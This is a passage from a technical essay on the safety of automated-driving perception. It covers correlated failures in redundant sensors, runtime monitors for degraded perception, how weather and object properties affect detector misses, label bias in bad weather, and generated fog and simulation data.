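Suppose each channel misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million cases. Now suppose half of each channel's misses come from one common-cause condition, such as wet snow sticking to the car. The condition is present in 0.1% of cases and makes each channel miss half the time:

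0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 250 per million

The remaining misses add only about 0.25 per million. The joint miss rate is therefore 250 times what it would be if the channels failed independently, although each channel still misses one object in 1,000 and would still pass the same separate test.

The result depends on how concentrated the shared misses are. In every row of this table, each channel misses one object in 1,000, and the shared condition causes half of those misses.

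| Cases with the shared condition | Chance that each channel misses in it | Joint misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 250 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 500 |

Redundancy works well when a common condition slightly degrades both channels, but poorly when a rare condition disables both. Rare conditions are also the ones a dataset is most likely to lack.

The calculation shows that data would be most useful for conditions that impair both channels. A developer who knows that wet snow is one of them can test both channels on the same snowy recordings. If at least one channel detects each of 299 independently recorded objects, the joint miss rate in snow is below 1% with 95% confidence. Snow would then contribute fewer than 10 joint misses per million. Conditions that impair only one channel need much less data, but the developer has to know which conditions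 impair both.

### How often do models fail together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the problem as a correlation. If two models each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then:

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

In the snow example, the correlation ρ is about 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.01 would give 11 joint misses per million, compared with one if the misses were independent.

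Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as counting the joint misses directly. For a joint rate near one in a million, ρ would have to be around 0.001 or less, and showing that takes roughly 3 million labelled objects. A developer therefore gets the saving that Mobileye describes only if they can justify independence in some other way, such as from sensor physics.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested how independent learned models are by training pairs of small neural networks to classify simple images. They varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and weight initialization method.

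| What the networks classified | Difference between the networks | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | None of the three | 0.71 |
| Handwritten letters | All three | 0.58 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | None of the three | 0.73 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | All three | 0.65 |
| Three-dimensional digits | Viewed from different directions | 0.24 |

Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their errors most, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58 and an error rate of about 10%, one network misread a letter in about 62% of the cases in which the other did. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalized the networks during training for making the same mistakes. This eventually pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

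Of these experiments, the one using different views of a digit comes closest to using different sensors, and it had by far the lowest correlation. It is still a crude stand-in, since a lidar and a camera differ in much more than viewpoint. The networks also made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a car's perception system, and their correlations may not carry over to rare errors. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

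Audi's A2D2 recordings offer some evidence from real sensors, though about degraded data rather than missed objects. The lidar data was degraded far more often in frames with spray than in frames with overexposed camera images. Two sensors can therefore fail almost independently in bright sunshine but together in the spray behind a lorry, and an average correlation would hide this difference.

Models trained on the same labels can fail together even when their sensors don't fail together. If annotators routinely overlook people standing behind barriers, a camera model and a lidar model trained on those labels can both learn to ignore such people. Tests against the same labels would not reveal these misses.

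*Early fusion* feeds the data from all the sensors into one model, so there are no separate channels. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that a developer can only test such a model directly. Weast adds that a model designed to use all its sensors may not cope when mud covers the camera. But early fusion can also detect objects that separate models would miss. For example, a pale shape in the image and three scattered lidar points may each be too weak to report alone, but strong enough when combined. A fused model could therefore be safer than separate channels, even though it is easier to argue that separate channels are safe.

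*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for test results that demonstrate that sensor failures are independent. In its example, two detectors with different cameras each find 85% of objects. Both would miss about 2% of objects if their failures were independent, but more than 5% if the failures had a correlation of 0.25.

### Partial backup and disagreement

The number of sensors is a poor measure of how well they back each other up. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. For example, a radar can confirm that a vehicle is ahead but can't read a traffic light. The lidar on the Tongji sweeping vehicle was also only a partial backup, because it reported pedestrians as static obstacles.

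According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can shift the positions one sensor reports relative to another's while both sensors still appear to work normally. This is a fault under ISO 26262, but it also weakens the redundancy that a SOTIF argument may rely on.

When two channels disagree, the car needs a rule. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses few obstacles but also brakes for the false alarms of both. Majority voting among three channels reduces both kinds of error. If each channel misses one object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, at least two channels miss the same object about three times in a million. But suppose one object in 1,000 is in snow, and snow affects all three channels so that at least two miss half of those objects. That gives about 500 joint misses per million, so voting only halves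 the miss rate of a single channel.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes such a vote and a related design in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system. Each sensor channel computes its own safety constraint. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path. The paper requires each channel to keep its original integrity level despite the redundancy. Its voting example also assumes that the car monitors extreme weather and responds by asking the driver to take over or carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so the argument for redundancy relies on self-monitoring.

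*The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that different perception channels produce many insignificant differences, so a car that takes a strict vote among them could keep switching to its fallback and stopping.

### The case for cameras alone

One argument for using cameras alone, as Tesla does, is that the car never has to resolve conflicts between radar and camera data. Roads are also built for human vision, and lane markings, signs, brake lights and hand signals convey much of their meaning through colour and shape. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, so the company can record more rare scenes than it could with a small fleet carrying expensive lidars.

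Mobileye says one of its development vehicles "can drive on cameras alone". It calls the camera subsystem the backbone of its design and uses the same technology in SuperVision, its hands-free driver-assistance product. A camera system can itself contain some redundancy. Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in one image and by triangulating between several cameras. The first method might miss a lorry of unfamiliar shape that the second detects.

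None of this helps if low sun saturates every camera that faces the pedestrian. Human driving shows that light usually carries enough information to drive by, but a particular camera may not record that information and a particular model may not use it. People also slow down and shade their eyes in low sun, and some still crash. Developers who use only cameras therefore need the most dataset coverage. They must use the dataset to show that the model works in darkness, glare and fog, or the car must recognise when it can't see well enough.

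### How a car can recognise poor perception

*Degradation detection* means recognising, while driving, that perception has become unreliable. The car can check its surroundings, its sensors, its model's confidence or how familiar the input is. Each check has its own triggering conditions.

| Run-time check | What it looks for | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitoring | Light, weather, road or speed outside the specified limits | Fog that the car can measure only with the sensors that fog impairs |
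| Blockage check | Part of an image that stays still while the car moves, or reflections that disappear | An empty road that returns few reflections even to a clean sensor |
| Uncertainty estimate | A doubtful output, or disagreement between models | A mistake that the models make with confidence |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | Learned features far from those of the training data | A half-hidden pedestrian of a kind common in the training data |

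Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the first check with a confidence estimate for an automated parking system. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and use a fault tree to identify the conditions that contribute to it. They then set numerical limits for those conditions. For example, they divide fog into five classes, the densest with visibility below 60 m. At run time, a Bayesian network uses the measured conditions to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

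They also let software refine the limits from simulated drives. Under one learned rule, a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside the operating limits if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside them if it is higher. Their table defines fog by visibility in metres, so if the rule uses the same unit, the system would accept thick fog and reject clearer air. The simulated drives may have included too few cases of heavy rain at that speed. Whatever the cause, a monitor that learns its limits needs its own argument that its data covers the relevant conditions.

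The usual measure of uncertainty is least effective at catching errors that models share. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images of letters and photographs into eight equal groups by how confident two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 in the most confident group and mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 in the least confident. Some of the confident "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels. The rest are the worst case for a monitor, because both networks give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

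*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a backup perception path that uses no AI. Several AI models perceive the scene in parallel, and a monitor checks whether their outputs agree closely enough. If they don't, a switch can pass control to the backup. Engineers can later use the recorded disagreements to retrain the models. The backup can't share the models' training gaps, though it can share their sensors. It also takes over only after the monitor detects a disagreement, so the AI models could stay in control if they agree on a wrong answer.

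### A monitor that missed the dangerous cases

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor with human-readable explanations. They ran a published object detector, YOLOv5, on images from the driving dataset BDD100k and recorded whether it missed an object in each image. They used 6,127 images for training and 2,626 for testing. The monitor's inputs were the weather, road type and time of day, plus measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.

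The monitor learns *fuzzy* rules, which apply to an image to some degree instead of fully or not at all. Each rule centres on a typical example p. An image with conditions o belongs to it with a strength of

1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the two sets of conditions, and σ measures how widely the rule's training images are spread. An image at distance σ belongs to the rule with a strength of one half.

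The software learned ten rules. Eight described conditions in which it classed the detector as reliable, such as a clear city street by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded the conditions in the other two, a dark city street on a clear night and an overcast city street by day, from the operational design domain. The remaining domain covered 87% of the test images. It included snowy city streets by day, which one rule classed as reliable, so a developer would want to know how many snowy images that rule was based on.

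They compared the monitor with four others, including one that raised alarms at random. The percentages below follow from their published figures.

| Monitor | Images with a missed object that it flagged | Images without one that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
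| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

Within the restricted domain, the fuzzy monitor flagged about 40 of the roughly 950 images with a missed object and raised about 33 false alarms. This means 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 41% expected from flagging images at random, since 41% of all the images contained a miss.

Most of those misses were harmless. Salvi and colleagues counted a miss as hazardous only if the detector overlooked a stopped car in the path ahead, which happened in 11 images (about 0.5%). The fuzzy monitor flagged none of the 11. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 24%, but the result gives no reason to rely on it.

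According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. These figures don't support that claim, although the fuzzy monitor did interrupt the driving function far less often. The comparison is also imperfect, because the share of images with a miss varies from 40% to 47% between monitors, and the neural network flagged 8% of images in one test and 77% in the other.

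Salvi and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to the restricted domain, which they say left little for the monitor to improve. But 41% of the images in that domain still contained a miss. A more likely reason is that the inputs describe the whole image. Average brightness is a poor indicator of whether a van is hiding half of the car ahead. The weather, road and time labels also came with the dataset, whereas a car on the road would have to infer them and would sometimes be wrong.

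Their safety calculation shows that such evidence is far from a usable limit. They assume a stopped car every 500 m and a crash whenever the detector misses one, which gives 5.1 crashes per 10,000 frames, or about 18 per hour at their rate of ten frames per second. Assuming that a single miss causes a crash is deliberately harsh, since by their own physics calculation a crash requires 14 consecutive misses. A better estimate would need video, because separate images can't show how often misses persist.

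### An alarm in time

An error monitor may respond too late. A car at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 33 m to stop. Suppose its model misses a pedestrian 40 m ahead, and the monitor waits for one second of suspicious frames before it raises the alarm. The car travels 14 m in that second, which leaves only 26 m to stop.

It is hard to avoid waiting for more frames before acting on a monitor's warning. If a monitor wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, a camera running at 30 frames per second produces a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Developers can suppress most isolated flags by requiring several in a row, but the vehicle keeps moving during each extra frame, which leaves less distance to respond.

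It is therefore safer to react to the low sun than to the missed pedestrian. The car can slow down as soon as it recognises the glare, before anyone steps into the road. If it can reliably detect people only within 20 m, its speed v in metres per second has to satisfy

v + v² / 10 ≤ 20

which gives 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Slowing gently from 50 km/h to that speed takes about two seconds and 23 m. The monitor doesn't have to predict individual errors for this, but it does have to know how far the model can see in this particular glare. Estimating that takes recordings of pedestrians in low sun, so the developer still needs some of the data that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

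Handing over to the driver takes longer. If the driver needs ten seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers 361 m in that time. Snow that builds up slowly on a sensor may allow that much time, but the glare at the end of a tunnel doesn't. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the alternative, a *minimal risk condition* such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The car has to reach it within a limited time and remain safe on the way, which is difficult if it can no longer detect the shoulder. The paper adds that the logic for switching between redundant systems introduces its own failure modes.

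A second sensing channel helps here because it can guide the car to a stop. Mobileye quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, as saying that the car "can continue operating safely" after one channel fails. If the other channel fails once per 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails while guiding the car alone for one minute is 1 in 600,000. That figure assumes ordinary conditions, but whatever disabled the first channel may also be impairing the second.

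Monitoring and redundancy are most effective when they address the same known condition. In the wet-snow example, if a blockage check detects the snow in 90% of cases and slowing down then prevents the harm, the rate of dangerous joint misses falls from 250 to 25 per million. The developer needs only 29 independent cases of snow-covered sensors, with no missed alarms, to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. This test is possible only because someone has already identified wet snow as a condition that can make the channels fail together.

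## Do listed conditions predict where models fail?

A developer who tests a blockage check on 29 snow-covered sensors assumes that the next one will behave similarly. Counting cells or pairs in a dataset relies on the same assumption. If a model misses 5% of pedestrians on every rainy drive, recordings from a few rainy drives predict the next one well. Suppose instead that it misses 1% on nine rainy drives out of ten and 41% on the tenth, perhaps because water collects on the lens. The average is still 5%, but a developer who records five rainy drives has a 59% chance of recording none of the bad ones and concluding that the miss rate is 1%.

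A listed condition is useful in a coverage argument if error rates differ between conditions but stay about the same from drive to drive within each condition. It doesn't have to predict individual errors. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector misses 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in the KITTI recordings and 3% of fully visible ones. If a fifth of pedestrians were largely hidden and the rest fully visible, the hidden ones would account for 69% of all misses. Occlusion is therefore worth listing, even though the detector would still find almost three in four of the hidden pedestrians.

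### Accuracy by weather

Researchers often measure robustness by adding artificial corruption to clear recordings, which has the advantage of keeping the rest of the scene the same. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes KITTI-C as containing 27 kinds of corruption for cameras and lidar, with five levels of severity. nuScenes-C and Robo3D are built in a similar way. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reports that the accuracy of camera models in an earlier benchmark fell sharply under fog, snow, low light and motion blur, by amounts that varied with the model's architecture.

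Researchers cannot control real weather in this way. K-Radar, a public dataset, has 58 sequences recorded with a camera, a lidar and a radar that also measures height. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares how well published models detect the sedans in this dataset. The figures below are 3D average precision, in percent.

| Model | Sensors | Normal | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow | Change, normal to heavy snow |
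|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 69.6 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 | −44.6 |
| TED-M | Camera and lidar | 77.2 | 69.7 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 36.3 | −40.9 |
| EchoFusion | Camera and radar | 51.5 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 14.2 | 40.2 | −11.3 |
| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 | −5.2 |
| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 | −5.4 |

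Losses are large for lidar in fog and heavy snow and small for radar, broadly as sensor physics predicts. The five models in the comparison that use lidar all score between 36.3 and 37.2 in heavy snow. Listed conditions could hardly predict performance better than this, since the weather label and the sensor together predict the score to within a point, whichever model is used.

The overcast column is harder to explain. Voxel-RCNN scores 12 points lower under clouds than in normal weather, although clouds don't weaken a lidar beam and even reduce the noise from sunlight. The radar model does better under clouds and in fog than in normal weather. The sequences probably differ in other ways, such as how far away the cars are, which could also explain some of the 45-point drop in heavy snow. There are only 58 sequences across seven weather categories, or about eight each, so a few unusual streets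 can noticeably change a category's score.

Scores in the sleet column depend heavily on the model. EchoFusion and DPFT both use a camera and a radar, but EchoFusion scores 14.2 and DPFT scores 51.6.

Results for cameras also vary widely. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) cites one study in which bad weather lowered mean average precision by about 3%, and another in which bad weather lowered it by 27% and night-time by 8%.

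### When more snow means fewer misses

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on two sets of winter recordings, WADS-3D from Michigan and CADC from Canada, and sorted the frames by the number of lidar points that came from falling snow. In both datasets, the detectors got better at finding cars as the snowfall got heavier, which a checklist of triggering conditions would not have predicted.

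Yang and Bos then removed the snow points with a filter. Average precision rose by 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly changed on CADC, so falling snow did some harm in the first dataset. But the detectors still did better on the frames with heavier snowfall. The difference was that the cars in those frames had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos think that snow lying on a car makes it larger and turns shiny paint into a matt surface, which reflects more of the pulse back to the sensor. Their separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles supports this. If they are right, a coat of snow would make the mirror-finished car in JAMA's test scenario easier for a lidar to detect.

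They also trained a statistical model to predict misses from properties of the car and the scene. On WADS-3D, snowfall had an importance below 0.03, while the number of points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40–50%. Snow could still matter, because if it changes the number of points on a car, the importance score for the number of points will include most of snow's effect.

The evidence is also limited, despite the thousands of frames. The correlation between snowfall and points per car is 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC, but the published p-values imply that these figures come from only 10 and 15 groups of frames. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) states that CADC covers just over 20 km of driving on three days. The result also applies only to cars. Yang and Bos leave open whether snow helps or hurts the detection of pedestrians, who rarely stay still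 long enough for much snow to build up on them.

Training data also changes the effect of snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a model trained on clear KITTI recordings scores 6.8 at detecting cars in CADC's snow. Adding CADC to the training data raises the score to 32.6, and training on CADC alone raises it to 47.9. Some of this gain must come from training on data from the same sensor used in the test, because CADC's lidar has 32 channels and KITTI's has 64.

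The gain fits the definition by Schmidt and colleagues, under which weather stops being a corner case once the training data include it. But K-Radar's training recordings include bad weather, and the best lidar models still lose about half their score in heavy snow, which suggests a limit to what such data can fix. Learning what a snowy car looks like doesn't restore points that the sensor never received.

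### Weather against object properties

Ponn and colleagues compared conditions most directly. They ran three camera detectors on 36,000 nuScenes images, grouped the objects by one property at a time, and measured the gap in recall between the best and worst groups.

| Property | Gap in recall across three detectors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Size of the object in the image | 84–89 |
| Category, such as car or pedestrian | 68–78 |
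| Occlusion by other objects | 38–48 |
| Part of the object outside the image | 40–43 |
| Distance | 29–37 |
| Direction the object faces | 18–20 |
| Night | 11–15 |
| Rain | 1–7 |
| Glare | 1–4 |

None of the detectors found any animals, the rarest category. Detection rates were about ten percentage points higher for adults than for children.

The method exaggerates the contrast between size and rain. Rain has only two values, so its gap is the difference between two averages. Size has many groups, including objects so small that the detectors miss them all. The properties are also correlated. In KITTI, for example, hidden pedestrians are farther away on average than visible ones (16.9 m versus 13.2 m), so distance may explain part of their higher miss rate in *Occlusion for Free*.

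The main weakness is that the recorded conditions were mild. Ponn and colleagues point out that nuScenes contains no very strong glare, so the small gap for glare may only show that the test was easy. In the part of nuScenes that Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) used for *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, visibility never fell below 6.3 km and rain never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, while heavy rain starts at about 6 mm per hour. They took their visibility and rain figures from the nearest weather station, which may have been some way from the car.

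They compared three camera and three lidar detectors on pedestrians in these mild conditions. Weather had little influence on misses. Misses by the camera models depended mostly on distance, apparent size and occlusion. Posture mattered more for the lidar models, which missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. A developer who lists only weather and light would overlook a sitting pedestrian on a clear day, which the Tongji team's list of unusual-looking people would probably have covered.

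The ranking of properties depends on how researchers calculate it. For the lidar model PointPillars, one method put posture and speed near the top. Another gave them little weight and ranked the pedestrian's length first, along with distance and location. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that such rankings don't necessarily show causes.

### What one label contains

A label such as "snow" covers a wide range of conditions. In WADS-3D, falling snow accounts for between 0.7% and 28% of the lidar points in a frame. *RAF* (2026) found a similar problem with K-Radar's weather labels, which are too coarse to capture how badly the weather has degraded the camera image. It sorts the 58 sequences by what the camera could see. The view is clear in 21 of them, and in nine, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no objects are visible. The remaining 28 contain images with both clear and blocked regions,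 so whether the camera can see a pedestrian depends on where in the image they are.

These studies show that conditions vary within a label, but they don't measure how much error rates vary between snowy drives, which is the figure needed for a coverage argument.

A developer using PeSOTIF, a benchmark designed for SOTIF, would choose a different model depending on whether the test images were degraded naturally or by hand. PeSOTIF consists of 1,126 frames chosen for bad weather, difficult light or unusual objects such as overturned trucks. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ten general models that process images and text with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4. On frames with natural degradation, Google's Gemini 3 had the highest average precision and recall. On frames with degradation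 added by hand, YOLOv5 had the highest average precision and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall.

Zhou and colleagues also drew a ruler along two edges of each image to help the general models state positions. Without the ruler, Gemini 3's mean average precision over all of PeSOTIF fell from 0.695 to 0.525. This drop is larger than many weather effects, and it came from how the researchers presented the image. PeSOTIF concentrates on difficult frames, so it is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how much each condition lowers accuracy.

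### Reference labels in the worst conditions

Heavy snow, fog or glare can hide a car or pedestrian from the annotators as well as from the model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concluded that the field had not solved the problems of reference data, test criteria and test scenarios, or of how these depend on each other.

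In K-Radar's nine fully blocked sequences, annotators couldn't have found the cars in the camera images. If they relied on lidar instead, cars that the lidar missed would have no label. An invented example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose there are 100 cars in heavy snow, and the lidar receives enough points from 70 for annotators to draw boxes. A lidar model finds 63 of those 70. A radar model finds 80 of the 100 cars, 56 of them labelled and 24 unlabelled.

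| Model | True recall | Recall against the labels | Correct detections counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 63% | 90% | 0 |
| Radar | 80% | 80% | 24 |

The labels reverse the order of the two models. They also make the lidar model look almost unaffected by the snow.

The same mechanism could contribute to Yang and Bos's surprising result. If heavy snowfall hid some distant cars so completely that nobody labelled them, the remaining cars would have more points on average and be easier to detect. Yang and Bos found no significant change in average distance, which is evidence against this explanation, but ten groups of frames are too few to rule it out.

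Testers can avoid this problem by establishing ground truth without relying on impaired sensors. They can put satellite receivers on the target vehicles, or label a stationary scene before the fog arrives. A fog chamber makes the second option practical. Seeing Through Fog, another public dataset, includes 1,500 samples from such a chamber and about 12,000 from the road. The chamber samples are less varied because the chamber can hold only a few objects on a short stretch of artificial road.

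### Misses that matter

Average precision counts a pedestrian on a distant pavement as much as one directly in front of the car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual evaluation on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes, is worse because it leaves out a partly hidden pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Researchers usually report results on a "reasonable" subset, which contains only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

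Models that look equal on this subset can differ greatly on the people it excludes:

| Model | Miss rate, reasonable subset | Miss rate, less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| APD | 8.8% | 46.6% |

These are *log-average* miss rates. Researchers measure the miss rate at nine confidence thresholds, which produce between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image, and take the geometric mean. At 30 images per second, that is between one false alarm every three seconds and 30 every second. A car uses only one threshold, and the average can hide a poor result at that setting.

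Feifel and colleagues propose separate miss rates for different groups of pedestrians. The foreground group contains clearly visible people within emergency braking distance, which they calculate as about 22 m for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. A pedestrian at that distance is roughly 190 pixels tall in the Cityscapes images. They also separate false alarms near real pedestrians from "ghosts", which are false alarms unconnected to any person and which they consider the most disruptive kind.

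This clearly improves on treating every pedestrian alike, but the distance limit depends on speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives about 45 m, so many misses that count as background at the lower speed would become foreground errors. The foreground also excludes people who are hidden. A child half hidden by a parked car 10 m ahead is grouped with other occluded people, including some much farther away. For SOTIF, a developer would want to count every person the car could still hit and list occlusion as a condition within that group.

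How misses are counted also affects how useful lists of conditions appear. Distance and size predict misses well partly because most missed objects are far away and small, and many of these misses are harmless. If a developer counts only people within stopping distance, distance and size vary much less, and occlusion, posture or glare may explain more of the remaining errors. The comparisons above between weather and object properties do not weight misses this way.

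### Finer lists

A label such as "snow" is too broad, but developers can divide it into levels. *CF-YOLO* (2022) sorts 2,100 photographs of snowy scenes into four levels by how much of the objects the snow covers, because detectors perform differently at different levels. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) measures seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99% and finds that performance falls as occlusion increases. Developers can use such a scale to look for the level at which a model becomes unreliable, which they can't do with a yes-or-no label, but they need data for each level.

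The most successful predictors are measurements of the signal, such as the number of lidar points on a car or its size in pixels. Their practical disadvantage is that a developer can order recordings of heavy snow, but not of cars with fewer than 20 points on them. It may therefore help to argue in two steps, with one set of tests measuring how road conditions change the signal and another measuring how often the model fails at each signal level. The first set could be reused for every model with the same sensors, so only the second would have to be repeated after retraining. This approach would also correctly treat the snow-covered car as an easy target despite the weather.

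The two steps work only if the signal measure captures what affects the model's performance. For example, two cars with 50 lidar points each differ in how easy they are to detect if one has the points spread over its whole side and the other has them all on its rear bumper. Learned slices could pick up such differences without anyone naming them, but researchers would still have to confirm the slices on new drives.

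### Forecasting errors on new drives

Ponn and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether labels predict errors. They used a statistical model to predict, from 15 properties of each object and scene, whether the detector RetinaNet would find the object. The predictions were right 82.6% of the time. If RetinaNet found about 63% of the objects, as the model's average output of 0.63 suggests, always predicting "found" would have been right equally often. Using the labels would then have cut wrong predictions by roughly half.

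However, the study split the objects by image rather than by drive, so the same parked car could appear in both the training and the test data. Most of the predictive power also came from object properties, which a list of weather and light conditions doesn't include.

A better experiment would freeze a perception model and forecast its miss rate on whole drives from days and places that nobody used to train the model or write the list. The researchers would make several forecasts for each drive. The simplest would be the overall average. Others would use the listed weather and light, then add object properties, then learned slices. The reference labels would have to come from a source that the weather doesn't impair, and only people within stopping distance would count. The result could be expressed as

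share explained = 1 − (F − s²) / (A − s²)

where F is the mean squared error of the forecast, A is the same for the overall average, and s² is the part that comes from counting a limited number of pedestrians. Suppose a model misses 5% on average and each drive has 400 independent pedestrians, which makes s about 1.1 percentage points. If the overall average is typically wrong by 4 points and the forecast from listed conditions by 2, the list explains about 81% of the real differences between drives.

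With a share that high, filling the cells would be a sensible use of a test budget. If that share were 20%, more recordings with the same labels would add little, and the developer would do better to find out why some snowy drives go so much worse than others. If learned slices explained far more than the list, they should be included in the argument even without clear names.

Existing datasets are too small to estimate reliably how much the miss rate varies between drives. With eight drives per condition, roughly what K-Radar has, the estimate is uncertain by about 27%, and with 30 drives by about 13%. Those figures assume that the differences are spread evenly around the average. If one rainy drive in ten has an unusually high miss rate, a sample of eight rainy drives has a 43% chance of including none of them, and even a sample of 30 has a 4% chance.

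## Can generated data stand in for rare real scenes?

A developer who has eight rainy drives and needs 30 can wait for rain to record the rest or generate them. Developers can generate data by altering real recordings, simulating the scene and the sensors, or producing whole scenes with a generative model. They could use this data for development or verification. For development, the data only has to improve the model, which a developer can check on real recordings. Verification is harder because the data has to show how often the model would fail on the road, in conditions for which there are few real recordings to check it against.

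Training a detector on generated images and testing one on them can give very different results. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) examined both uses with images of Korean streets. On real recordings, a detector trained only on generated images reached 90% of the accuracy of one trained on real images of the same scenes. But a detector trained on real images kept only 61% of its accuracy when tested on generated versions of real scenes.

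### Adding fog to a recording

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add fog to clear camera and lidar recordings in four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the distance d to every pixel from the image alone.
2. An engineer chooses a visibility, and the software converts it to the extinction coefficient β = 3 / visibility.
3. The software blends each pixel with the colour of the fog.
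4. It weakens each lidar return for the trip out and back, and calculates how strongly the fog itself would reflect the pulse. If the fog's reflection is stronger, it moves the point closer to the sensor.

The blending formula is:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × e^(−βd) + fog colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Both sensors get the same β, which keeps them broadly consistent. But the lidar measures its distances, while the network estimates the camera's. In a test on KITTI, about a fifth of the network's estimates were off by more than a factor of 1.25. Suppose the visibility is 100 m and the network places a car at 50 m when it is really at 40 m. The image then shows the car as it would look at a visibility of 80 m, while the lidar data still correspond to 100 m.

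The method leaves out radar. This is acceptable for fog, which hardly affects radar, but it would not be for heavy rain.

Rain is harder to add because it changes surfaces as well as the air. To keep the camera, lidar and radar data consistent, the road has to look darker and more reflective in the image, the lidar pulses have to bounce off the same puddles, and spray has to rise behind the same lorry in all three. The water on the windscreen, the lidar's window and the radar's cover also has to match the rainfall. Software that draws streaks across an image and deletes some lidar points at random reproduces none of these effects.

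Altered recordings have the advantage of keeping the labels from the clear originals, so even a pedestrian whom no annotator could see in the fog has a label. But the traffic also comes from a clear day, and Mohamed and Huang point out that there are usually fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets in real fog.

### Simulating the scene and the sensors

In physics-based simulation, an engineer builds a three-dimensional scene and gives each surface a material. The software calculates the light that reaches the camera, the part of each lidar pulse that returns, and the radar echoes. Radar is the hardest to simulate because small details of an object and its surroundings can greatly change the echo.

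*FogDrive* (2026) contains about 660 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, half by day and half by night, with camera, lidar and radar data. Each scene keeps the same geometry as the fog changes, so any difference in a model's errors comes from the simulated fog. Real recordings of fog rarely have a matching recording of the same scene in clear weather. In the published experiments, adding radar to a camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density. However, if the simulator was designed so that fog doesn't affect radar, this result partly reflects that design choice.

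A simulated scene also lacks whatever its builders left out. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines *digital twins* (detailed virtual copies) of two road intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles. The twins contained no walking pedestrians. The simulated vehicles were smaller than the real ones and had fewer lidar points, and the boxes around them were tighter than those human annotators draw.

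### Generating scenes with a learned model

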